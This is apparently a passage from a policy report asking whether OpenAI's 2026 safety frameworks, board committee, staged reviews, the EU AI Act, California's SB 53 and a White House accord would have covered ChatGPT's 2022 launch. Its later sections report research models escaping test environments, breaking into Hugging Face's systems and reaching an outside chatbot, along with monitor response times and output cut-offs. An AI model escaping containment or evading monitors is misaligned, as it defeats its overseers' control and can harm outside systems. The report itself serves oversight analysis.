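| Safety and Security Committee | A "major" model release | The committee and the full board | The committee with the full board | Probably not |
| Commitments to attorneys general | None needed | The committee | The committee | No, but the committee could have acted |
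| Staged reviews | A frontier model moves to a wider group of users | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI | Possibly |
| Safety cases | A frontier training run | OpenAI | OpenAI, by halting training | No |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | A general-purpose model on the EU market | EU regulators, on request | The European Commission, afterwards | Yes, but months earlier |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or designation | The European Commission | The European Commission, afterwards | Not on launch day |
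| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training calculations | The public, through a report | Nobody | No |
| White House accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Internal team, auditor, board committee | Not specified | Probably not |

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

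Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, reviews both and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is what OpenAI considers "safe enough to deploy". The leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, but only if the change could plausibly take the system over a threshold that the existing safeguards don't deal with. ChatGPT could be described as a change of that kind to GPT-3.5, but the model was far below any such threshold. In April 2025, when GPT-3.5 was about three years old, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology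 and cybersecurity.

The harms that ChatGPT did cause are also not the type the rules cover. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also be immediate or irreversible. Thousands of wrong answers on a programming site fall far short of severe harm, and volunteers can clean them up.

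The framework's first version, from December 2023, had included persuasion as a category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Persuasion was the old category most closely related to audience size, but OpenAI had measured how persuasive a model was, not how many people would use it. The first version therefore probably wouldn't have covered ChatGPT's launch either.

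OpenAI was still using these thresholds in November 2026, when it rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories, according to EconoTimes. The company may rewrite the framework, since in August it called the original 2023 version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. Because the rewrite would respond to more dangerous models, it could easily add thresholds without adding anything about audiences.

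### The committee that can delay a release

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. Its chairman is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and its first members included Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board in 2022. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee and the full board can together delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's concerns.

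This is a big change from 2022, when no known rule required anyone to tell the directors anything. But the announcement doesn't define "major", and the company's leaders decide what to brief the committee on. In November 2022 those leaders considered ChatGPT so minor that apparently none of them mentioned it to the outside directors, so they probably wouldn't have classed it as a major model release. Still, the committee also receives regular reports on how models behave after release, so its members would probably have heard about ChatGPT from management by early 2023.

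The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments. Under one, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under another, directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Kolter doesn't sit on the business's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

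With that power, the committee could have delayed ChatGPT merely because OpenAI had set no limit on sign-ups, without having to show that the model was dangerous. But it would have needed to know about the launch, and the commitments don't appear to require notice of every release, either to the committee or to the attorneys general. Kolter's presence in the room helps only if somebody raises the subject there. A rule requiring notice whenever a type of model first opens to the public would close this gap and add very little work.

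### Reviews before wider use

OpenAI published its newest rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It wrote them after a research model escaped from its test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The document divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explained that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

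A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives more detail on the reviews:

- Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour.
- Before the public can use it, OpenAI runs more safety tests and looks again at any alerts from employees' use. It publishes a system card for its most advanced models and has outsiders test the most capable ones.

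The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at any stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to a rule about access, because the stages differ in who can use the model, and it applies without anyone having to forecast an audience. Whether it would have applied to ChatGPT depends on the meaning of "frontier" and "release". The rules cover frontier models, meaning OpenAI's most capable, and in November 2022 that was GPT-4. A more generous reading would include GPT-3.5, which was arguably the most capable model the public could use. Opening GPT-3.5 to the public might not have counted as a release, because developers already had it and OpenAI has no separate stage between developers and everyone else. But ChatGPT ran on a new version trained for dialogue, and a careful reviewer could have insisted that this version had never been released.

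If the 2026 rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to review the safeguards formally and would probably have published a system card. It did neither in 2022. The chatbot might well have passed the review, since testers considered it no riskier than existing models.

OpenAI is also working on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them. These safety cases concern training, so they have little bearing on a decision to release a finished model. A similar rule in 2022 could conceivably have covered ChatGPT's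 RLHF training, but much of that work was over before executives ordered the launch.

### European and Californian law

The EU and California both use the number of calculations in training as a rough measure of a model's ability. Engineers usually estimate this number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ calculations.

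OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-3.5. The model would have needed about 32 times as much as GPT-3 to reach the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and about 317 times as much to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. It was very probably below that EU threshold and almost certainly below California's.

The EU's AI Act has a lower tier too. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model that produces language counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ calculations, and GPT-3 took about three times that. Companies that offer such models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules cover free products, and calling ChatGPT a research preview wouldn't have exempted it, because the Act's research exemption covers work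 done before a model goes on the market.

ChatGPT's model would therefore have been subject to the Act. But OpenAI's duties would have begun in March 2022, when it first offered GPT-3.5 models to developers. The launch would not have needed anyone's approval, and at most OpenAI would have had to update some documents.

The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and may consider how many registered users it has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

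This is the clearest case of a law that takes popularity into account, but it can apply only after release, when there are users to count. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and a designation would surely have taken much longer. By the time it took effect, OpenAI might already have replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models since August 2026, but it doesn't license them before release.

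California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. A company must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases it, and opening an existing model to more people doesn't count as a modification. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue in 2022, so these extra duties wouldn't have applied to it even if GPT-3.5 had been far larger. The law doesn't let officials block a release in advance.

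Under both laws, much depends on what a company writes in its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026, counts harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is a much lower bar than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still "the foundation" of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

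The size of the audience can affect what OpenAI does about a model that the two laws already cover. OpenAI considers a model's distribution when it chooses safeguards, and it must update the model's report for the EU if a new use materially increases the risk. But a large audience can't bring an uncovered model like GPT-3.5 under the framework unless the Commission designates the model.

### The White House accord

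On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Donald Trump's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, pointed out). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

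1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

OpenAI was testing GPT-4 in November 2022, so it would have needed these procedures at the launch. The people running them would have been looking for dangerous abilities in GPT-4, and nothing in the accord would have required them to examine a chatbot built on an older model. The fourth layer might still have helped. The outside directors depended almost entirely on Altman and his colleagues for information, and regular reports from an auditor would have given them another source.

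The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On their own, the four layers are too general to determine whether a particular launch would comply.

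The federal government also reviews some frontier systems under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether those reviews would cover a free chatbot. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Capability against popularity

The hypothesis mostly holds, since none of these rules would clearly have required anyone to review or report the launch beforehand on the basis of its potential audience.

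The thresholds of 2026 were written for far stronger models, so no model from 2022 could be expected to reach them. But OpenAI and Microsoft designed the Deployment Safety Board's threshold for the models of the time, and it apparently didn't cover ChatGPT either, which is better evidence for the hypothesis than a thought experiment about the 2026 rules.

The exceptions are the rules that don't depend on capability alone. The board's committee can stop a release that looks harmless if the committee knows about it, the staged reviews begin when more people get access, and the Commission can consider the number of users.

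Rules about capability do restrict access to models that are already known to be dangerous. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A rule that covered ChatGPT would have had to limit access before any dangerous ability was known.

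The rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, and the launch of ChatGPT wasn't one, so failing to cover it isn't necessarily a fault. A rule that sent every product that might become popular to the Safety Advisory Group would take up time its members need for models that can hack into hardened systems. The gap is also smaller than it was, because a company launching a big consumer product today would normally build it on a recent model that the rules already cover. These are good arguments against a full safety review for every wide release, but poor ones against telling the directors about it.

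New legislation may not cover such a launch either. OpenAI said in 2026 that it wanted Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" safety regulation. A law of that type would exclude a free chatbot on an older model for the same reason that SB 53 does.

### Evidence that OpenAI follows its rules

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision is the best evidence that the newer rules have some force. Earlier that month, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had rated a model Critical for the first time and accepted that it needed stronger safeguards. Kolter's testimony about two delays that his committee requested is further evidence. OpenAI gave up something valuable in each case, and the accounts of November 2022 describe no comparable decision.

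OpenAI's record on containing models is more mixed. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reported, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. By November it had a system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though somebody still has to give the order when the automatic controls don't act. The same week, California said it had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

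Altman had promised independent researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but OpenAI's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

All of this concerns OpenAI's most capable models, which its rules are designed for and which reporters and officials watch closely. To find out whether OpenAI could still launch a product like ChatGPT without its directors knowing, outsiders would need a list of the releases that its leaders have judged too minor to mention to Kolter's committee. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.
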